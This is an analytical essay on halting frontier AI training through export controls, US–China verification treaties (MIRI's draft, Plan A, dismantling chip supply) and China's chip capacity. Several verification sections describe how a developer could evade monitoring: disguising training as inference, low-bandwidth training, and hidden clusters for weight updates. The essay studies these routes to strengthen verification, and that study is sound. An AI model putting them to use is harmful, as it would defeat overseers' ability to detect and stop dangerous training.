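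*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips by 11 May. If each chip counts as one H100, together they could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous system requires 10^28 FLOP, a single project with all the chips would have enough. The licences were for many buyers (Tencent's share was 150,000), and none of the chips had shipped by May. But a government that wanted to keep every rival below 10^28 FLOP could not have issued these licences.

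Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing. On 16 November the department restricted the rental of chips abroad and required additional licences for sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Nvidia also said it had stopped selling H200 chips to China.

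### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

The executive branch made all these changes without a vote in Congress. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would limit that freedom. As introduced in December, the bill required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 going to a company from China or five other countries. It set lower limits for dense chips and a separate limit on memory speed, which the H20 exceeds. The department would have to send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution against the sale.

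The department would also have to certify that the sale did not harm America's advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. This test is meant to preserve a lead, whereas halting rival projects would require a limit on how much compute any one project could hold, which the bill did not include.

Congressional review alone would probably stop few sales, because the president can veto a resolution that blocks one. The procedure comes from the law on arms exports, and Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block a sale under that law, none of them successful. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 was stricter. It would ban sales of chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and of new chips designed to fall just below that limit. It would also cancel existing licences.

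Supporters tried to include the act in the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed that defence bill every year for half a century. But Congress can still remove individual measures from the bill, as it did in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House persuaded it to drop the GAIN AI Act, a milder measure that would have let American customers buy chips before Chinese customers.

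The 2026 defence bill had a difficult start for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate version included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act in November but did not endorse the act.

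House and Senate leaders then agreed to put all three bills into the final package. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The defence bill had not yet passed, and its final text was unpublished. Eastland reports that it would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent. An 18-month ban might help a bloc keep its lead, but that is a short time to halt rival projects.

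### What the controls have achieved so far

The difference in compute is large. The CSIS projection gave China about a quarter of the two countries' combined AI chips at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the computing power because its chips were weaker. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, which leaves 29% for everyone else, including China.

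The difference between the models is much smaller. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and whose leading developers are mostly Chinese, were about four months behind the best models. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic's estimate for China is "at least several months". None of these figures is exact. Estimates based on open models can miss private ones, and Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

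A gap in compute can be roughly converted into time. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, the rate that Sastry and colleagues reported, an 11-fold gap equals about three and a half doublings, or 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. The threefold gap in the CSIS projection would equal about ten months. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a gap of only 1.6- to 2.2-fold, so Chinese developers are doing better than their country's share of chips would suggest. They may be pooling chips, getting more of them than the estimates include, copying American models, or training more efficiently, but this calculation doesn't show which.

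A rival can keep advancing even while the bloc stays ahead. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, an 11-fold gap persists, and the rival reaches each level of compute 21 months after the bloc. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, China likewise gets the capabilities of the best American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Halting the rival would require limiting its compute, however fast the bloc's own compute grows.

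Nobody can say how much of the present lag the controls caused, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted. Without the controls, Chinese models might be as good as American ones or better, in which case even a four-month lag is an achievement for the controls. The lag might also be much the same, because Chinese developers have less money too, as Anthropic acknowledges. Statements from the developers are better evidence. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist saw at most a 20% chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years, and gave the shortage of compute as the main reason. A company that wants more chips has a motive to say this, but it is unlikely to have invented the shortage.

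The record is also a poor test of strict withholding, since the United States has never tried it for long. Nvidia legally sold the H800 in China for several months and the H20 for longer. Beijing caused part of the shortage in 2025 and 2026 by telling Chinese companies not to buy H20s and later to pause their H200 orders. The lag of a few months shows that leaky controls did not stop Chinese developers. Tighter controls might delay them for longer, but nobody has measured by how much.

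### The bloc's own laboratories

The halt condition covers every project, but even perfect withholding would halt only the rivals' projects, and the projects with the most compute are American. If a dangerous system requires 10^28 FLOP, an American company will probably train it first, and export controls do nothing to prevent that. This is a problem for anyone who fears that any developer could lose control of such a system, because withholding restrains the projects that are furthest from building it. It is not a problem for someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI.

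A lead over China might give American developers time to be careful, as Anthropic would argue, but those developers also compete with one another. A two-year lead over DeepSeek does not let Anthropic slow down safely if OpenAI is a month behind. Leading developers also help their pursuers, because distillation works only when there is a better model to copy. Anthropic wants measures to stop distillation, but these control access to models rather than chips.

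Belfield's proposal is a partial exception, because members would have to regulate their own developers before they could buy chips. Regulators could refuse to approve training runs they considered too risky. If they refused every run above some size, the agreement would amount to a joint halt among its members. But Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together in a secure public-private project, which he argues would be safer than leaving the work to competing companies. The world would then depend on the project's safety tests, because the agreement would deny chips only to non-members.

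## The view that rival states can halt together by counting chips

A joint halt would also bind the American laboratories that export controls do not restrict. The United States and China would both stop their largest training runs and together keep other countries from starting any. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a narrower halt would soon fail. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

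Rival governments would not rely on each other's promises, so a joint halt needs verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Most designs start by counting the chips. Three recent ones differ mainly in what they would then do with them. One would keep the chips under guard and ban large training runs, another would let their number grow at a controlled pace, and the third would destroy them.

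### MIRI's ban on large training runs

Scher and his colleagues wrote MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but could carry out a smaller one without telling anybody. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP, which matters because a developer could otherwise improve a powerful old model.

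These limits are low. The ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the earlier example, and some public models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could go on using such models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They chose a cautious number because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

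The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a monitored facility (16 would have cost about $500,000 in 2025). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or linked by a fast connection, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading them over several racks. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but they would reach 10^22 in 18 days and 10^23 in six months. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore break both of the lower limits, and counting chips would not reveal it.

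States would have to track new chips from the factory, and also find the chips that companies already own and move them into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips are worth this trouble, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored rather than on their share of the total. This follows from the halt condition.

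Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Approved training runs could use only techniques on a whitelist, and inspectors would examine the code and data before a run began. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

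Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could monitor most of it through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a few researchers can test an idea on a small computer and keep the result to themselves.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Taiwan could take part without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

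These vetoes would reassure both governments but could make the limits hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If better methods leaked and the safe limit fell, one government could keep the old limit by refusing to agree. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where someone suspects a violation. Either government could apparently block a visit to its own sites, although the draft also has both countries gather intelligence independently.

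The halt would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggested that one condition for lifting it could be that the alignment field had been solving problems for years. Writing in late 2025, they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that new methods could make it less effective.

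### Plan A's controlled rise

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal that allows AI to keep improving. The group's earlier *AI 2027* described a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which governments follow the group's preferred policy, which it calls Plan A. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

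In Antoine Buteau's summary, *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, the two governments first restrict new frontier training while companies keep running existing models. They then let AI improve under a ceiling that they raise gradually, and pause again in 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, so that researchers can work on alignment. Governments also auction permits for scarce robots and computing capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens.

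Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against hackers, and those that trained models would have to publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. The article compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent.

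*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says Plan A would track 98.5% of chips. If the remaining 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were missing, a single project could have 300,000 of them. It could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and nearly 4 × 10^27 in a year. This would defeat MIRI's agreement, but it would be less serious for Plan A, which mainly tries to keep secret projects far behind the legal ones. In one branch of Plan A's story, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million.

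Plan A could succeed even if a secret project eventually reached the required compute, because the project might get there years late, and by then the governments would have better AI and more experience with it. That advantage would not help if attack is much easier than defence, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes. In that case, a covert project with 500,000 H100s would be dangerous however many chips its competitors had.

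Plan A also has to prevent either government from using its legal data centres to break the deal. Ideally, every chip would carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop it at any time. Until that exists, the governments would use cruder switches. They could also put data centres where the other side can destroy them. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. Buteau calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

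The threat may work well against a government that suddenly takes over its own declared data centres, because the government would lose them before it had gained much. But the threat does nothing about undeclared chips. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host data centres placed there partly so that they can be bombed.

Plan A's approach to research is nearly the opposite of MIRI's. Plan A would require companies to publish their new methods, though not the finished models, because a company has less reason to race for a discovery it has to share. One reader objected that an efficient new algorithm, once published, might let anyone build a superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories to keep such discoveries secret. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each use it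 in a hidden project. Secrecy would therefore still leave the algorithm with the two states best able to cheat. A member of the AI Futures Project has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, and not on openness alone.

### Krueger's proposal to dismantle the supply chain

In April 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the simpler proposal that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He offered this as an alternative to the two options presented in a documentary about AI, which were heavy government surveillance and letting terrorists build bioweapons. Governments could buy out the companies and pay generously for any chips missing from the records. They might have to watch former industry workers in case they started again in secret, but he thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

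Krueger thinks that consumers would lose AI but little else, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. This probably understates the loss. Advanced factories also make the processors for new phones and laptops, so manufacturers would have to return to older designs. He is more convincing when he says that the plan needs an international commitment and becomes less effective with every year of delay, as more chips and better models spread.

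The main advantage of decommissioning both the chips and the supply chain is that nobody could restart quickly. Under the MIRI draft, a government that left the agreement would still have its chips and could resume large training runs at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild after decommissioning both, which would give others much more time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and hoped that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

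A reader of *AI 2040* asked why the governments in the story did not dismantle the chip supply chain, since they had already agreed to so much. He had little confidence that regulators could control algorithms. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a smoother AI. Regulators in other countries would take months to understand it, and by then everyone would have copied it. He doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, whereas chips, factories and EUV machines are physical objects that governments know how to control.

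In its reply, the Plan A side accepted that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. It worried mainly about a covert project with, for instance, 100,000 hidden chips. Such a project would gain little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but it might have the most computing power in a world without them. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^28 FLOP. If the project found methods ten times more efficient, it could get the same result in under ten months.

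The reader thought this unlikely. He reasoned that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not want a secret AI project, and he put the chance that spies would find one at over 70%. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden cluster would shrink if its owners could not replace them. These are personal estimates, but chip failure is important because better methods can make a stockpile more useful only if the chips still work.

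### From a declaration to a breach

All three plans require states to find the existing chips, including Krueger's, because nobody can destroy a chip without finding it. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and wants to break MIRI's limit in secret:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The chips would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, which many companies could afford. They would draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, far less than the 32 megawatts of the larger cluster in the earlier example. The building would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary industrial site in satellite images, so inspectors would have to find the project mainly through records and informants.

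The process starts with a baseline declaration of each state's chips and their locations. Other states then check the list against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and reports from spies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding something. Most of the chips should still be fairly easy to find. According to the Kokotajlo interview summary, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The example needs only one in 20,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so those chips could easily be part of the other 1%.

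Auditors would have to count the factories' rejected chips as well as the good ones, since a factory could record working chips as scrap and sell them secretly. Sales of high-bandwidth memory would provide a useful second count, because there are only three main suppliers. If the memory makers had supplied enough for a million processors and the factories reported 900,000, the auditors would know to investigate the difference.

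Each new chip would then go into a registry with its owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale or breakdown. Inspectors could compare the registry with factory output. If the factories had made 20 million chips and the registry accounted for 19.9 million, the missing 100,000 would be enough for 100 projects like the one in the example. Many of the missing chips might have broken before the registry began, and inspectors could not easily tell.

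Inspectors would next visit the declared sites to count chips and check serial numbers, and visit suspicious undeclared sites at short notice. Location verification by timed signals could reduce the number of visits, but a chip in the right building can still do forbidden work. The company might keep its 1,000 H100s in a large declared data centre and tell inspectors that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would then need workload verification to find the training run.

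The last step is the response, and there may be little time. The 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a monthly inspector might arrive a day or two late. A cluster of 25,000 could get there in about 28 hours. Under MIRI's draft, states would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which take months or years to work, and could disrupt a project by other means if those failed. Large data centres would need either inspectors on site at all times or a machine that stops the chips automatically. Punishing the company afterwards might deter others, but it would not remove the trained model, which the company could already have copied.

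### Telling training from running a model

Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic, but they move different data. Inference takes in a short question and sends out an answer. In training, thousands of chips usually share the work, so they must constantly send one another large files of numbers used to update the weights. A monitor can therefore look for this traffic or prevent it.

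Plan A would prevent large training runs by removing the fast network that connects the racks of chips in a data centre, leaving a slower one to carry users' questions and the model's answers. One set of notes on the plan includes an example in which each rack can send only 10 megabytes a second. A full update for a trillion-parameter model is about a trillion bytes, so sending it would take 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, instead of a few seconds.

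A determined developer could use training methods that send less data between chips. In one public training run, each group of chips worked alone for 30 steps and then sent its update, compressed 146-fold. In the notes' estimate for a trillion-parameter model, each group would calculate for five minutes and then spend about 50 minutes sending the result, which makes training roughly ten times slower. The 1,000 H100s would then need about 290 days instead of 29. The estimate is very uncertain, because the public run involved a much smaller model and only 20 groups, while a frontier data centre would need thousands.

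Regularly wiping all of each rack's memory and reloading only approved weights would make such methods harder, because the changes from training could not build up. In an early test, however, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and may have left more than 100 terabytes untouched, mostly because of its storage drives. A contributor to Plan A's verification proposals suggested moving the drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

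Inspectors could also record the data going in and out of a rack and replay a random sample on another computer. If the rack was running the approved model, the same inputs should produce the same outputs. The sample can be small. If inspectors check one output in 1,000 and the owner has faked 5,000, the chance that they miss every fake is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. The method works only if the original calculation is exactly repeatable, which current systems do not guarantee. Making it repeatable slows a system by about 5%, according to the AI company Thinking Machines.

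A harder problem is who should own the computer that does the checking. If the inspectors own it, they can see what program it runs, but they might also learn commercial secrets or read users' conversations. Limiting its outgoing connection to a thousand bits a second would protect the weights of a large model, which would take about 250 years to copy, but not a training trick that can be described in a paragraph. If the data centre owns the computer, the secrets are safe, but the inspectors cannot read the program and have to judge it from outside.

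One proposal for checking from outside how chips are being used is to require that every output be reproducible from fixed weights, a small input and a small amount of computing. An input of a million tokens takes up only about two megabytes, and a training run on a trillion tokens would exceed that limit about a millionfold. Another proposal is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its data. In one experiment with tiny models, producing the proof took over a million times longer than the calculation. Checking only a sample would help, but experts say that a proof must also cover all the text the model has already read, which can require thousands of times more computing again.

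Measuring electricity use sounds much simpler, since training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns, but a developer could presumably disguise training as chatbot inference. In a test described in the notes, an AI system was asked to train a small network so that its power use traced the outline of a reclining man, and it did this reasonably well.

Some modern training also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make good attempts more likely. A developer could produce the attempts on monitored chips, where they would look like ordinary use, and update the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to catch the developer loading the new weights onto the monitored chips. A rule allowing only approved weights on those chips would help,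 if inspectors could enforce it.

These checks can help Plan A without making training impossible. The notes set a target of slowing training by a factor of 1,000, on the reasoning that secret chips elsewhere would then be the larger danger. A halt at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is more demanding, because a data centre with a million H100s, slowed a thousandfold, could still do as much training as 1,000 unrestricted chips and would reach that limit in the same 29 days.

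### How ready the methods are

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to verify rules on large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Because there are six, a state that cheated would need to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues wrote that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, and much of the equipment still needs building and testing.

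Approaches that rely on human inspectors could start soonest because they need no new inventions to begin, though they are slow and intrusive. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then introduce automatic monitoring to reduce the number of inspections. Inspectors could verify a complete shutdown much more easily than compliance with a rule that allows inference, because a switched-off data centre uses almost no power and sends no data.

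Attached devices could be retrofitted to existing data centres, because network recorders and bandwidth limits do not require a new chip. An operator can remove a cable in an afternoon, although rewriting the software to work without it would take longer. According to the Kokotajlo interview summary, the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* gives one to two years for developing the verification technology, which would be quick for equipment that two hostile governments both have to trust.

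Changing the chip itself would take longer, because designers would have to add the new features to a future model and factories would then have to produce it. One estimate puts the earliest date at 2028. Millions of older chips would still lack the features. Some existing chips can already report what software they are running, but researchers have repeatedly broken the security that such reports rely on, and China might suspect Nvidia of helping an American company forge them. A proposed alternative would lock each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor whose design anyone could inspect. The notes on Plan A report little sign of progress since the first paper on this idea.

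The designers acknowledge much of what is missing. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip, the full list of chipmaking equipment and the procedures for monitoring an approved run to later annexes. They describe methods for checking chips remotely as being at an early stage, and note that an owner could refuse to install the necessary update. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement. The person who answered the notes for Plan A agreed that several questions remained open, including how much repeatable calculations would cost the largest companies and how much secret data a checking computer might leak. He also did not know how to limit bandwidth without blocking video, which some legitimate AI systems need to send and receive in large quantities.

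## Whether China can make its own frontier chips

Export controls affect a rival that makes its own chips only through the machines and materials it still imports. Of the countries under these controls, only China is close to supplying its own chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already makes the AI chips that Huawei designs, and CXMT, the country's largest memory company, has begun to make HBM. Chinese engineers are also building lithography machines, which have long been the hardest part of the supply chain to copy.

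### How an EUV machine works

Before lithography, the wafer gets a coating of photoresist, a chemical that changes where light falls on it. The narrowest line a machine can draw depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus:

narrowest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor of 0.3 is typical of a well-tuned factory. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they can draw lines as narrow as about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so it can draw lines as narrow as about 12 nanometres.

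Light with such a short wavelength is difficult to make. In ASML's machine, the laser turns each droplet of tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, but it also throws out tin particles that would soon coat the nearest mirror. EUVIC Optics, a Chinese start-up, protects its mirrors with a flow of hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news report.

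The light is also difficult to focus. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, about 2.8% of the light remains (0.7^10). If a rival's mirrors reflected 65%, only about 1.3% would remain, and its machine would need a light source about twice as strong to work at the same speed.

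Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's mirrors, and ASML makes the light sources itself, having bought the Californian company Cymer in 2013. Gigaphoton of Japan was developing a light source at about the same time. Its source reached 118 watts in a ten-minute test in late 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, but Gigaphoton did not become a second supplier. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so a newcomer would have to spend years and a great deal of money to compete for very few orders. The Chinese government can accept a poor financial return if it wants independence badly enough, but its engineers still have to solve the technical problems.

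### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. It makes smaller features by multiple patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times. If one exposure gives lines and gaps 43 nanometres wide, two interleaved patterns give about 21 and four give about 11, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure.

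Multiple patterning takes more machine time, and every pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If a process needed 34 extra steps and each spoiled 2% of the chips, only half would survive (0.98^34 is about 0.5). The real loss seems to be about that large. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

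Large chips have the lowest yields, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of the chips on a wafer work when each is the size of a phone processor (137 square millimetres), only 12% would work at 800 square millimetres. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two silicon dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. On the same assumption, about 18% of those dies would work. The yield would be 35% for its successor, the Ascend 950, which has two 400-square-millimetre dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to raise the yield. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders cannot check any of these figures directly.

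SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until 2030. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

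### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. An earlier Gulf News report, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), described a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips like the 910C.

The Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, and the 910C about 80% on paper. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, a mix of the two, come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 1.6 million dies, made into 910Cs, would come to about 640,000. Huawei's chips do worse in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, and at that rate the 1.6 million dies are worth about 480,000. A fair range for Huawei is therefore half a million to 900,000 H100-equivalents.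 Cambricon and other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter more, since Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI compute at 80%.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. That is about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's output, although Nvidia makes only four times as many chips. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's total computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a figure of 5.3% for 2025 and, like Anthropic, a forecast of about 2% for 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is growing so fast, and it can fall even while Huawei's output rises.

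Huawei is trying to close the gap by introducing new chips sooner. In September 2026 it moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the one before. But launching chips earlier does not mean Huawei can make more of them. At the event where it announced the change, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough to meet demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

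SMIC's process will improve too little to double a chip's performance, so Huawei has to put more silicon into each package. Nvidia is doing the same with denser silicon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by next year, and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. That year Huawei plans to start stacking one layer of AI processor on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Stacking doesn't require an EUV machine, and China can still import most of the equipment for it. But a stack fails if either layer is defective, and its middle is hard to cool.

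Huawei also makes up for weak chips by joining more of them together. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips this year, whereas Nvidia links 72 in its fastest network. Data travelling between distant chips in such a large system shares crowded connections, so the extra chips help only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software is not yet very good. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek now plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, to run its models rather than train them. If DeepSeek could also train on 160,000 of these chips at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days.

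The table converts Epoch AI's production estimates into the training compute that a single project could get in a year if it had all of the chips, again running at 40% of their top speed. This is a worst case for a halt, because many companies want these chips and most of the chips will run finished models rather than train new ones.

| One year's production | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
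| Huawei 2026, with only Chinese-made HBM | about 120,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Huawei 2026, with all its sources of memory | 880,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Huawei 2028, with only Chinese-made HBM | about 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Huawei 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^29 |
| Nvidia 2026 | 23 million | 2.9 × 10^29 |

If a dangerous system requires 10^29 FLOP, China cannot train one with a single year's domestic chips until about 2030, but if 10^27 FLOP is enough, one project would need less than a tenth of the chips Huawei makes this year.

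### Memory is the tightest stage today

Most of Huawei's 2025 chips used HBM from a stockpile. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what Chinese companies can make and what it can smuggle.

CXMT is having trouble making HBM. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people familiar with the company, who say that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, the generation before the newest, meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good parts. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like the generation before it. CXMT is starting limited production anyway, which suggests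 that its customers are short of memory. Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies have raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory has become more expensive.

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. This estimate may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not say who makes the HBM it sells as its own. CXMT could begin mass production in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware).

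Huawei partly avoids the problem by using slower memory. About 750,000 of the chips it makes this year will be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a kind of memory found in phones and laptops, and CXMT makes plenty of it. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing the user's prompt, the part of inference that needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic. Including these chips would raise Huawei's all-Chinese output in 2026 from 120,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000. They would be poor for training, but a government that cared only about one large run might accept the inefficiency.

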